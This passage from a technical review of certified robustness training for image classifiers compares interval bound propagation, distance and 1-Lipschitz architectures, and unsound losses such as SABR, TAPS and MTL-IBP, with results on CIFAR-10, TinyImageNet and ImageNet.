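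Mao and colleagues conclude that exact bounds impose extreme regularisation, which they see as the reason certified networks lose accuracy. But the count of free signs holds only if no weight is zero. If the second layer just copies its inputs, each output has only one path from each input, and IBP is exact whatever the first layer computes. With enough zero weights, a network can therefore compute any linear function and still have exact bounds, but it needs more width because each hidden neuron feeds only one output.

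### Tightness before and after training

At initialisation, random signs again make the true radius grow only as √n with n hidden neurons, while the IBP radius grows as n. For normally distributed weights, Mao and colleagues derive a tightness of about

√(π/(2n)) ≈ 1.25/√n.

This is 0.056 for 500 hidden neurons, and quadrupling the width halves it. Depth lowers tightness much more because the ratios multiply. A seven-layer linear network with at least 500 neurons in every hidden layer starts with a tightness of at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. ReLUs raise tightness slightly. About half of the neurons are inactive at any input, so a two-layer network behaves as if it were half as wide, and its tightness is √2 times higher. IBP initialisation doesn't change tightness.

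IBP training raises tightness, and Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for deep linear networks. They separate the ordinary loss from the extra loss that the box causes, and show that a small gradient step on the extra loss never lowers tightness. The proof assumes that changing the weights affects the IBP radius far more, in relative terms, than the true radius. For example, if the true output radius is 10ε, it must be at most about 1/22 as sensitive to the weights as the IBP radius. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. Training also minimizes the ordinary loss, which could lower tightness.

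The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer CIFAR-10 network with IBP at increasing radii, and its tightness rose to 0.98. Adversarial training hardly changed the tightness.

### Wider and deeper networks in practice

Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers, even though a deeper network can represent more functions and so should fit its training images at least as well. Tightness fell up to seven layers and then rose. Mao and colleagues take this to mean that deeper networks need stronger regularisation to keep their bounds usable.

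The fall beyond seven layers is good evidence that gradient descent failed to find better weights that exist. A layer that copies its non-negative inputs changes neither the output nor the interval bounds, so a thirteen-layer network can reproduce a seven-layer one exactly if the added layers are wide enough. The deeper network therefore has weights that certify as many training images as the shallower one.

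Width had the opposite effect. Mao and colleagues trained the standard seven-layer network at 0.5 to 16 times its usual width. Each increase raised the share of training images that were certified, but by less each time. Tightness fell slowly as width increased.

The gains on test images were small. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with natural accuracy in brackets, for networks four times as wide on MNIST and twice as wide on the other data sets. SABR applies IBP to a small box around a point found by an attack, and IBP-R uses interval bounds only as a mild penalty.

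| Data set and radius | Method | Standard width | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.10 (98.83) | 98.23 (98.86) |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 98.20 (98.99) | 98.32 (98.99) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 93.26 (97.44) | 93.35 (97.66) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 93.38 (98.82) | 93.85 (98.48) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85 (67.93) | 56.18 (68.06) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87 (78.43) | 62.03 (80.46) |
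| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84 (79.24) | 63.28 (79.89) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17 (47.35) | 33.98 (47.83) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12 (50.78) | 34.95 (51.56) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.46 (25.33) | 19.92 (25.40) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21 (28.63) | 21.36 (28.97) |

Certified accuracy rose with width in ten of eleven comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and fell slightly in the other, IBP at 8/255. Mao and colleagues write that width improved it in all settings. There is only one figure per setting, and most of the gains are small enough that any one of them could be chance. But ten rises out of eleven would be unlikely if width made no difference.

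Width matters much more in small networks. Mao and colleagues also trained dense networks with six hidden layers on MNIST at 0.1. Going from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89% and natural accuracy from 85.70% to 90.31%, even though the bounds became looser (tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803).

Kaulen and colleagues compared five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255: one with five layers, one with nine, and three widths of a seven-layer network. They tuned each network for four training methods and looked at the Pareto front, the set of results that no other result beats on natural or certified accuracy without doing worse on the other. The wide seven-layer network did very well throughout, but other networks also appeared on the fronts. With SABR, networks of standard width made up more than half of the front, mostly where certified accuracy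 was high. The five-layer network appeared on the fronts of MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP.

A wide network can imitate a narrow one by setting the extra weights to zero. A narrow network can therefore perform better only because it was easier to train, generalised better or was easier to verify. Kaulen and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and warn that their limit of 300 seconds per image may have favoured small networks.

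### Why width helps more than depth

Mao and colleagues explain the benefit of width with a theorem about narrow layers. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Suppose the data have d coordinates but lie in a flat, randomly oriented subspace of only k dimensions. A layer of k neurons can record each point's position in the subspace, and the next layer can reconstruct the point exactly.

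A box around the point does not lie in the subspace, and it comes out wider. When d is large, these two layers multiply the true radius by about 0.8√k on average and the IBP radius by about 0.64k. For k = 100, the factors are about 8 and 64. A narrow layer may therefore do no harm to an ordinary network and still make the bounds too loose to be useful.

With d neurons in the narrow layer, one for each input dimension, the network can copy its input, and the IBP box keeps its size. Training still has to find weights like these, because other weights in the same network can give much looser bounds. For example, if the narrow layer applies a random rotation to the input and the next layer reverses it, the true radius is unchanged, but IBP multiplies it by 0.64d, which is about 2,000 for a CIFAR-10 image.

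Extra layers don't offer a comparable benefit. Each one adds paths whose contributions can cancel in the true sum but not in IBP's. Tightness falls exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width, so Mao and colleagues argue that a wide network needs less regularisation than a deep one to make up for its low initial tightness.

The advantage of wider networks seems specific to certified training. Mao and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wu and colleagues in which wider networks had higher natural accuracy but less stable outputs under perturbation. That study dealt with empirical robustness, for which loose bounds don't matter.

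### Neurons that cannot widen a box

The looseness of IBP comes largely from affine layers, whose neurons can respond by more than ε when every input changes by ε. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) proposed replacing them with neurons that compute a distance:

output = max over i of |x_i − w_i| + b.

An l-infinity distance neuron outputs the l-infinity distance between its input x and its weight vector w, plus a bias. This distance is the largest of the terms |x_i − w_i|, so if no input changes by more than ε, the output doesn't either. For example, with inputs of 0.2 and 0.7, weights of 0.5 each and zero bias, the differences are 0.3 and 0.2, so the neuron outputs 0.3. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the output stays between 0.2 and 0.4.

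The same holds in every later layer, so each logit changes by at most ε, however deep the network is. The margin between two logits therefore falls by at most 2ε. A margin above 2ε proves robustness, and computing it takes one ordinary pass through the network. For a radius of 8/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the margin has to exceed 0.063.

An affine layer has the same guarantee if the absolute weights of each neuron add up to at most 1, but such a neuron can only average its inputs. If it weights 100 inputs equally and one rises by 1, its output rises by 0.01, whereas a maximum can rise by 1. The distance neuron also computes |x| directly, and its interval bounds are exact. No ReLU network can be certified on the earlier three-point example at every radius below 1, but 1 − |x|, built from one distance neuron, can.

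The maximum makes training difficult because its gradient is sparse, depending only on the input with the largest difference. A neuron that takes a whole CIFAR-10 image as input has 3,072 distance weights, but each image produces a nonzero gradient for only one of them. Likewise, a neuron in a later layer passes a gradient back to only one neuron in the previous layer.

The usual remedy is to start training with a smoother distance,

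(Σ |x_i − w_i|^p)^(1/p), summed over the inputs i,

and to increase p gradually until the sum is close to the maximum. The gradient for each weight is proportional to |x_i − w_i|^(p−1). With differences of 0.3 and 0.2, the smaller one gets two thirds of the larger one's gradient at p = 2, about 6% at p = 8, and practically nothing at p = 100. But the 2021 paper also shows that the guarantee holds only for the maximum. With any finite p, a layer can increase the size of a perturbation, so during most of training the margins aren't valid certificates.

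*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) generalised the distance neuron in a design called SortNet. A SortNet neuron sorts the differences |x_i − w_i| by size and takes a weighted sum of the sorted list. Sorting keeps the guarantee, because if each input changes by at most ε, so does each value in the sorted list. If the absolute weights in the sum add up to at most 1, the neuron's output also changes by at most ε. Putting all the weight on the largest value gives back the distance neuron, and the paper proves that SortNet can represent every l-infinity-distance network exactly. Spreading the weight over several values lets more inputs receive a gradient.

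On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet reached about 40% certified accuracy with about 55% natural accuracy. The best certified accuracy that Kaulen and colleagues list for IBP-based methods at this radius is 35.44%. At 2/255, SortNet has lower certified accuracy than the best IBP-based method, at about 57% compared with 64.54%.

### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

A similar idea works for the Euclidean norm, which measures a perturbation by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A function is 1-Lipschitz in this norm if its outputs are never further apart than its inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build such networks. If the input moves by ε, the logit vector moves by at most ε, and the difference between any two logits changes by at most √2 ε. A margin of M therefore proves robustness up to a radius of M/√2. For the common radius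 of 36/255, the margin must exceed about 0.2.

Certified accuracies for the ℓ∞ and Euclidean norms are not comparable. The corners of a CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ box with radius 2/255 lie a Euclidean distance of 111/255 from its centre, so a Euclidean certificate at 36/255 does not cover them.

A chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz. ReLU layers are 1-Lipschitz, and so is any affine layer whose weight matrix never lengthens a vector. In general, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network, but with ordinary weights this bound is usually far too large. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, avoid this problem. In the example with a tightness of 1/2, the first layer is √2 times an orthogonal matrix. Both layers have a constant of √2, so the product is 2, which is exactly the constant of the function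 2x₁. IBP's bound for the same network is too large by a factor of two.

Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to keep the weights orthogonal or nearly so:

- A penalty in the loss pulls each weight matrix towards orthogonality. It usually stops short of the goal, so the constant is only approximately 1.
- A formula computes the weights from free parameters. For example, exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal for any square matrix θ, and in two dimensions it is a rotation. Gradient descent can then change θ freely, but every training step has to evaluate and differentiate the formula in every layer.
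- The optimiser itself moves only between orthogonal matrices. It removes the part of the gradient that would break the constraint and then turns the old matrix by a small rotation.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used the third approach to train much larger networks. Each update is small, so a few terms of a power series approximate its rotation well, and computing them adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. To stop the approximation errors from accumulating, they replaced every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data.

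Convolutions are harder to constrain than plain matrices. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if all it does is shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. They therefore shift some channels by one position and mix the channels with orthogonal matrices. They also replace ReLUs with an activation that takes the absolute value of some neurons. An absolute value has a slope of 1 or −1, so it doesn't shrink the gradient during backpropagation, whereas a ReLU blocks the gradient wherever the neuron is inactive.

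Attention, the central layer of modern language models, is not Lipschitz. It multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its sensitivity has no upper limit. Researchers have designed replacements with a bounded Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Results in the Euclidean norm

A 1-Lipschitz network always has valid certificates, but they may be too small to be useful, so the loss has to reward large margins. A simple choice is max(0, √2 ε − M), where M is the margin. This loss is zero only when the image has a certificate at radius ε. With losses of this kind, certified accuracy has risen steadily. The next table gives the percentages that Hu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. The AOL design dates from 2022 and BRONet from 2025. The extra images come from a generative model.

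| Network | Parameters | Extra images | Natural | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
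| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Extra images helped more than a better architecture. They raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 by 12 points, while replacing BRONet with a LipNeXt of similar size raised it by 3.4 points. Without extra images, the larger LipNeXt had higher natural accuracy than the smaller one but certified fewer images at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small data set.

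On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 57.0% natural accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached 49.3% and 37.6%, or 52.3% and 40.7% with extra training images. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt certified 22.4% of the images, compared with 14.2% for an earlier design.

Hu and colleagues also varied width and depth separately, using 400 of the ImageNet classes and a radius of 1. With 32 layers, quadrupling the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. With a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 64 layers raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, and 128 layers gave 26.8%. IBP training, by contrast, had peaked at seven layers. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but they fit the view that depth hurts IBP training because errors in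 the bounds multiply from layer to layer, while orthogonal layers have no such errors.

### Whether the search gets easier

Good functions exist for these designs. Brau and colleagues point out that the Euclidean distance to a classifier's decision boundary is 1-Lipschitz. The signed distance, positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, makes the same predictions as the original two-class classifier and gives the largest possible certificates. Like the theorem for IBP, this result puts no upper bound on the size of the network needed to compute the function.

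For l-infinity-distance networks, a fairly small construction certifies all the training images of CIFAR-10. Give the first layer one neuron per training image, with the image as its weights, so that each neuron outputs the distance to its image. The second layer has one neuron per class and computes

logit of class c = C − min over images i of (distance to i, plus 0.21 if i is not in class c),

where C is a large constant. A distance neuron can do this, because |u − w| = w − u when w is larger than u, and the maximum of such terms is a constant minus a minimum. Two training images of different classes are at least about 0.21 apart, as Yang and colleagues found. On every training image, the correct logit is therefore C and all the others are C − 0.21. The margin of 0.21 is more than three times what a radius of 8/255 requires. The network has about 154 million weights, not many more than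 AOL. Like the earlier bump network for IBP, it only memorises the training images, so it would classify new photographs badly.

Reaching good weights by gradient descent is still hard. Jovanović and colleagues note that l-infinity-distance networks have their own optimisation difficulties. Bohang Zhang and colleagues tackled these in 2022 by changing the loss and training strategy while keeping the distance neurons, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from about 33% to about 40%. A gain this large without a new layer type suggests that the earlier training had missed much better weights.

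Euclidean designs had a different problem. According to Hu and colleagues, earlier 1-Lipschitz networks often underfitted even CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and making them larger soon stopped helping. This was partly because keeping the weights orthogonal made large networks slow to train. The larger LipNeXt networks overfit CIFAR-10, so on that data set generalisation now seems to be a bigger obstacle than finding weights that fit the training data.

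The choice of architecture therefore changes the search problem more than it removes it. Every setting of the weights comes with a valid certificate that takes little compute to produce, so training no longer has to look for weights that suit a verifier. It has to find large margins instead, using neurons with sparse gradients or matrices that must stay orthogonal. The certificates can still be too small. Wherever the margin changes more slowly than the Lipschitz constant allows, the true distance to the decision boundary is larger than the certified radius, and only training can close that gap.

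## Training losses that drop the guarantee

The training loss doesn't have to be a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, because a verifier certifies the network after training. Since 2022 the leading methods have trained on unsound losses, which only approximate the worst case, and then proved robustness with a complete verifier. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) lists the best published results for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. Training on the IBP loss alone gave 56.18% certified and 68.06% natural accuracy. Training on an unsound mixture of an attack loss and the IBP loss gave 63.78% certified and 80.09% natural accuracy.

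### A robust input that IBP cannot certify

A toy network with one input x and two classes shows how a sound loss can be too demanding. Its layers compute

a = R(x) and b = R(−x),

p = R(a + b) and q = R(a − b),

margin = 2 − p − 0.5q.

Take the input x = 0 and a radius of 1. The margin is 2 − 1.5x for positive x and 2 − |x| for negative x. Its smallest value in the box is 0.5, at x = 1, so the network is robust. IBP puts a and b in [0, 1], p in [0, 2] and q in [0, 1], which gives a lower bound of 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5. That bound combines p = 2, which requires a = b = 1, with q = 1, which requires b = 0. A complete verifier needs only one split, at x = 0. For x ≥ 0, b is 0 and IBP proves a margin of 0.5. For x ≤ 0, a is 0 and IBP proves a margin of 1.

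Training on the IBP loss keeps changing the weights anyway. One way to obtain the certificate is to shrink the output weights of p and q by slightly more than a fifth, since 2 − 0.8 × 2.5 = 0. If x = 1.5 belongs to the other class, the original network classifies it correctly with a margin of −0.25, but the shrunken weights raise the margin to about +0.2 and misclassify it. The change lowers natural accuracy to obtain a certificate that a stronger verifier could have issued for the original weights. Other weights might satisfy IBP without lowering accuracy, but a small network may have no such weights, or training may not find them.

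In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) call this effect over-regularisation. They split IBP's worst-case output into its value at the centre of the box, which reflects accuracy, and the radius that IBP adds to it, which reflects robustness. Training has to balance the two. If IBP overstates the radius, training puts too much weight on reducing it.

### SABR

The method that Müller and colleagues proposed, small adversarial bounding regions or SABR, applies IBP to only part of the box. It runs a PGD attack to find a point x_adv, then moves this point inwards just far enough for a box of radius λε around it to fit inside the original box. If x_λ is the result,

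SABR loss = IBP loss on the box of radius λε around x_λ.

With λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and with λ = 0 it is adversarial training. Müller and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.7 at 8/255. The loss is unsound because a point outside the small box may have a higher loss.

In the toy example, an attack that ends at x = 1 with λ = 0.5 gives SABR the box [0, 1], on which IBP computes the exact margin of 0.5. An attack that starts to the left of 0 ends at x = −1. SABR then uses the box [−1, 0] and gets a margin of 1, which is too high.

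Shrinking the box reduces IBP's error more than proportionally. Müller and colleagues show that when the radius entering a ReLU layer grows slightly, the average radius leaving it grows at the rate

share of always-active neurons + ½ × share of unstable neurons.

In their IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network, about 26% of the neurons were active on unperturbed images. The rate is therefore about 0.26 for a tiny box and approaches 0.5 for a huge one, where almost every neuron is unstable. Halving a box thus more than halves the average radius after such a layer, and these reductions multiply from layer to layer.

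The position of the small box matters a lot. With λ = 0.1, it holds 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the original volume for a CIFAR-10 image. Müller and colleagues varied the position with λ = 0.05 at a radius of 2/255 and tested 1,000 images. They also replaced IBP with the tighter CROWN-IBP bound.

| Version of SABR | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| box centred on the image | 82.5 | 27.4 |
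| box at a random position | 84.1 | 28.3 |
| weaker, one-step attack | 80.8 | 58.2 |
| box may stick out of the original | 80.0 | 61.9 |
| CROWN-IBP instead of IBP | 80.3 | 56.7 |

Simply using a smaller radius is not enough, then. The box has to be where the network is weakest.

### TAPS and STAPS

IBP's errors grow with depth, so another option is to stop using IBP partway through the network. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, split the network into a feature extractor and a classifier. Their method, TAPS, uses IBP to compute a box around everything the extractor can output, then searches this box with attacks on the classifier. Each wrong class i gets its own attack, which looks for the point z in the box where that class gains the largest lead d_i over the correct one:

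TAPS loss = log(1 + Σ exp(d_i)), summed over the wrong classes i.

IBP overestimates the range of the extractor's outputs, while the attacks underestimate the classifier's worst-case loss over that range, so the errors partly cancel. In the toy network, with the split after a and b, the attack finds a = b = 1, where the margin is 0. No input produces this point, so TAPS still underestimates the worst-case margin here, but by less than IBP does.

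COLT, described earlier, also attacked hidden layers, but it had to freeze the layers before them because no gradient could pass back through the attack. TAPS trains both parts together by means of an artificial gradient rule. If the attack ends at z in a coordinate with bounds l and u, the lower bound receives the share

max(0, 1 − 2(z − l)/(u − l))

of the gradient, and the upper bound is treated symmetrically. A point on the lower bound passes its whole gradient to l, and a point in the middle passes nothing to either bound. With a simpler all-or-nothing rule, natural accuracy was poor even though the loss was the same, so the way the gradient flows can matter as much as the loss.

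Mao and colleagues multiply the TAPS loss by the IBP loss to get the final objective, and give the TAPS gradient five times as much weight. They also combine TAPS with SABR to make STAPS, which starts from SABR's small box instead of the full one.

### Mixing the attack loss with the IBP loss

De Palma and colleagues asked whether such machinery was necessary. They tried three simple mixtures of the loss at an attack point, L_adv, and the IBP loss on the full box, L_IBP. A single number α between 0 and 1 sets the share of IBP:

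CC-IBP loss = cross-entropy of the margins (1 − α) × (margins at x_adv) + α × (IBP's lower bounds)

MTL-IBP loss = (1 − α) × L_adv + α × L_IBP

Exp-IBP loss = L_adv^(1−α) × L_IBP^α

CC-IBP mixes the margins, MTL-IBP mixes the losses, and Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses. For the same α, attack point and weights, the MTL-IBP loss is at least as high as the other two. The next table compares all the losses on the toy input. Unless stated otherwise, the attack ends at x = 1.

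| Loss | Margin used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary loss at x = 0 | 2 | 0.13 |
| attack that ends at x = −1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| attack that ends at x = 1 (true worst case) | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| SABR, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| STAPS, λ = 0.75, before multiplication | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Exp-IBP, α = 0.5 | – | 0.68 |
| SABR, λ = 0.75 | 0 | 0.69 |
| TAPS, before multiplication | 0 | 0.69 |
| CC-IBP, α = 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
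| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | – | 0.72 |
| IBP | −0.5 | 0.97 |

De Palma and colleagues call a loss expressive if one parameter moves it continuously and monotonically from the attack loss to the IBP loss. Their three mixtures and SABR are all expressive. They argue that this property matters more than the exact formula. The table below gives the best results published by 2023 on any ReLU network, with certified accuracy first and natural accuracy in brackets.

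| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 56.18 (68.06) | 34.97 (48.94) | 19.92 (25.40) |
| SABR | 63.28 (79.89) | 35.13 (52.38) | 21.36 (28.97) |
| TAPS | 61.56 (75.09) | 35.10 (49.76) | 20.82 (28.34) |
| STAPS | 62.98 (79.76) | 34.65 (52.82) | 22.16 (28.98) |
| CC-IBP | 63.78 (80.09) | 35.27 (53.71) | 26.39 (38.61) |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24 (80.11) | 35.44 (53.35) | 26.09 (37.56) |
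| Exp-IBP | 61.65 (80.61) | 35.04 (53.97) | 26.18 (38.71) |

The jump on TinyImageNet came largely from tuning. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR, it did about as well there as their own mixtures. This supports their view that the formula matters little. It is weaker evidence that expressiveness itself matters, because methods without that property did not get the same tuning. Kaulen and colleagues later tuned every method systematically and found that recent progress was smaller than claimed.

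### How much IBP to keep

All these methods have a setting that controls how much IBP remains in the loss, and the papers varied it. Mao and colleagues moved the split in TAPS on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and certified each network with both IBP and MN-BaB, a complete verifier that uses multi-neuron relaxations.

| ReLU layers left to the attack | Certified by IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Adversarial | Natural |
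|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (IBP training) | 53.54 | 56.14 | 56.32 | 67.27 |
| 1 | 41.86 | 57.48 | 57.78 | 70.10 |
| 3 | 34.41 | 58.23 | 58.89 | 71.88 |
| 5 | 24.36 | 61.56 | 63.00 | 75.09 |
| 6 | 24.90 | 61.11 | 62.73 | 75.40 |

With less IBP in training, the network became more accurate and more robust, but IBP could prove less and less of that robustness. Müller and colleagues saw the same pattern with SABR when they reduced λ from 1 to 0.0125. Natural and adversarial accuracy rose, while the share of inputs that IBP could certify fell quickly. The share that MN-BaB could certify rose at first and then fell. The share that DeepPoly could certify fell more slowly than IBP's, without rising first.

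A network can also become too hard for a complete verifier to check. Mao and colleagues varied the weight of the TAPS gradient relative to the IBP gradient on MNIST at radius 0.3 and measured the average time per certificate.

| Weight on TAPS | Natural | Adversarial | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP loss only | 97.6 | 93.37 | 93.15 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 97.86 | 93.80 | 93.36 | 4.5 |
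| 5 | 97.94 | 94.01 | 93.62 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 98.25 | 94.43 | 93.02 | 15.7 |
| 15 | 98.53 | 95.00 | 91.55 | 42.8 |
| 20 | 98.75 | 94.33 | 82.67 | 73.7 |
| TAPS loss only | 98.5 | 94.50 | 17.50 | 817.1 |

For the last three rows, certification stopped after two days, so the figures cover only part of the test set. The network trained without the IBP term resisted attacks on 94.5% of the images, slightly more than the one trained with it, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 17.5%.

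The best α for the three mixtures depends strongly on the radius. At 8/255, De Palma and colleagues found the best balance near α = 0.5. At 2/255, the best α was about 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and close to 0.1 for Exp-IBP. Such small values matter because the IBP loss can be far larger than the attack loss. If the attack loss is 0.5 and the IBP loss is 50, MTL-IBP with α = 0.01 doubles the loss to about 1, while Exp-IBP raises it only to 0.52, so Exp-IBP needs a larger α.

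### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are still much more accurate than certified ones. Two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of that accuracy to certified networks through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both methods, the teacher is adversarially trained and has the same architecture as the student.

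In February, De Palma added such a term to CC-IBP and called the result CC-Dist. The student imitates the teacher's features, meaning the values that enter the last affine layer. For each feature j, the method mixes the student's value at the attack point with its IBP bounds, using the same α as CC-IBP, to get a low value l_j and a high value u_j. If t_j is the teacher's feature on the unperturbed image,

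CC-Dist loss = CC-IBP loss + β × Σ max((l_j − t_j)², (u_j − t_j)²), summed over the features j.

The added term is small only if the student's features stay close to the teacher's throughout the mixed interval. De Palma set β to 5 divided by the number of features in all the main experiments. The table gives averages over six training runs for each network. ImageNet64 is ImageNet with the images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

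| Data set and radius | Natural, CC-IBP | Natural, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 | 81.59 | 63.51 | 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 | 55.18 | 34.89 | 35.05 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 | 43.86 | 26.45 | 27.61 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41 | 28.62 | 13.56 | 14.12 |

All the gains except the one in certified accuracy at 8/255 are larger than the uncertainty between runs. Similar terms for SABR, MTL-IBP and the interval penalty IBP-R also raised natural accuracy at the small radii, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. Their gains in certified accuracy were about a point or less, and only the gain for MTL-IBP was larger than the uncertainty between runs.

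The teachers are nearly impossible to certify on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, De Palma could certify 1.2% of the first 500 test images for the teacher and 64.4% for the student. On the full test set, the teacher's natural accuracy was 88.23%, compared with 81.55% for the student. At 8/255 the difference in natural accuracy was 23 points, and De Palma suggests that distillation helps less there because the two networks are less alike. Teachers trained without attacks produced worse students.

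He also suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255, where SortNet certifies about five points more. In principle, their expressive power cannot be the problem, because SortNet computes a continuous function and the theorem of Baader and colleagues guarantees that there is a ReLU network that IBP can certify almost as well. That network may be far too large to train, however.

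AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues published in June, keeps the teacher separate from the bounds. Its loss is

(1 − α) × KL(teacher on x, student at x_adv) + α × IBP loss.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities at the point found by attacking the student are from the teacher's on the unperturbed image. Melis and colleagues prove that this term gives the same gradients as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. In the toy example, a margin of 0.5 at the attack point gives the correct class a probability of 62%. With an ordinary label, training would push that probability towards 100%, and the gradient with respect to the margin would have size 0.38. If the teacher's probability is 90%, the gradient has size 0.28 and vanishes once the student reaches 90%. The student therefore doesn't have to become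 more confident on perturbed images than the teacher is on clean ones.

Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy among current methods for ReLU networks on several standard image benchmarks. With both methods tested in the same set-up, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was up to 5.4 points higher than that of distillation of robust features, though the difference was usually smaller.

### Verifier, objective or search

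Part of the improvement over IBP training comes from stronger verifiers, because researchers certified most older networks with weaker methods. Müller and colleagues checked some of them again with MN-BaB. The certified accuracy of a published CROWN-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose from 54.0% to 58.19%, compared with 62.57% for SABR. The stronger verifier accounts for about half of the original gap. No sound verifier could close the rest, because the older network classified only 59.58% of the images correctly under attack. At 8/255, the IBP-trained network had 35.30% certified accuracy and SABR had 35.25%, so SABR's only advantage there was three points of natural accuracy.

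The experiment with the TAPS split shows how much the loss and the verifier depend on each other. MN-BaB certified only 2.6 points more than IBP did on the IBP-trained network, but 37 points more on the best TAPS network. With IBP as the only verifier, TAPS would have seemed far worse than IBP training. The dependence is weaker on the larger data sets, TinyImageNet and ImageNet64, where De Palma and colleagues beat the earlier published results even with incomplete verifiers.

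The rest is more likely due to a better objective than to an easier search. Müller and colleagues computed the IBP loss over the full box for a SABR-trained network and found it much higher than for an IBP-trained one. SABR therefore did not succeed by minimising the IBP loss better, and we would not expect a stronger optimiser for that loss to find SABR's weights. Weights that are better than SABR's and also have a low IBP loss may still exist, and the existence theorem implies that they do for very large networks.

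The loss closest to the true worst case does not always train the best network. Mao and colleagues support the idea that unsound losses are better objectives because they are closer to the worst case, using a small MNIST network on which the TAPS loss came closest to the exact value. De Palma and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 images held out from training. They could not compute the exact worst-case loss, so they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds per wrong class to get a tight upper bound. At 2/255, the networks with the best balance of accuracy and robustness came from losses that overestimated even this bound.

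That makes sense if training must make the network easy to verify as well as robust. An exact worst-case loss would not encourage weights that are easy to verify, and the MNIST network trained on the TAPS loss alone shows what can happen without that encouragement. The IBP term provides it, and α or λ sets how much. Pure IBP training provides more than a verifier that can split cases needs. Mao and colleagues likewise found, in their work on propagation tightness, that IBP training makes the bounds tighter than robustness generally requires.

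This explanation does not require the loss to be unsound. The sound CROWN loss with smoothing, discussed earlier, beat MTL-IBP on five-layer networks at small radii. IBP over-constrains the network because its bounds are loose, and an unsound loss relaxes that constraint with much less computation than a tighter bound does.

The search still matters, and some of the evidence for this is quite direct. When Müller and colleagues used the tighter CROWN-IBP bound inside SABR's small box, certified accuracy fell by more than four points, so the paradox of certified training persists even there. For TAPS on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mao and colleagues tested every network under every split. The network trained with one ReLU layer in the classifier scored best under all of them, even against networks trained for the split in question. Those networks had missed better weights for their own criterion. (The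 score was accuracy on the attacked features, not the loss itself.)

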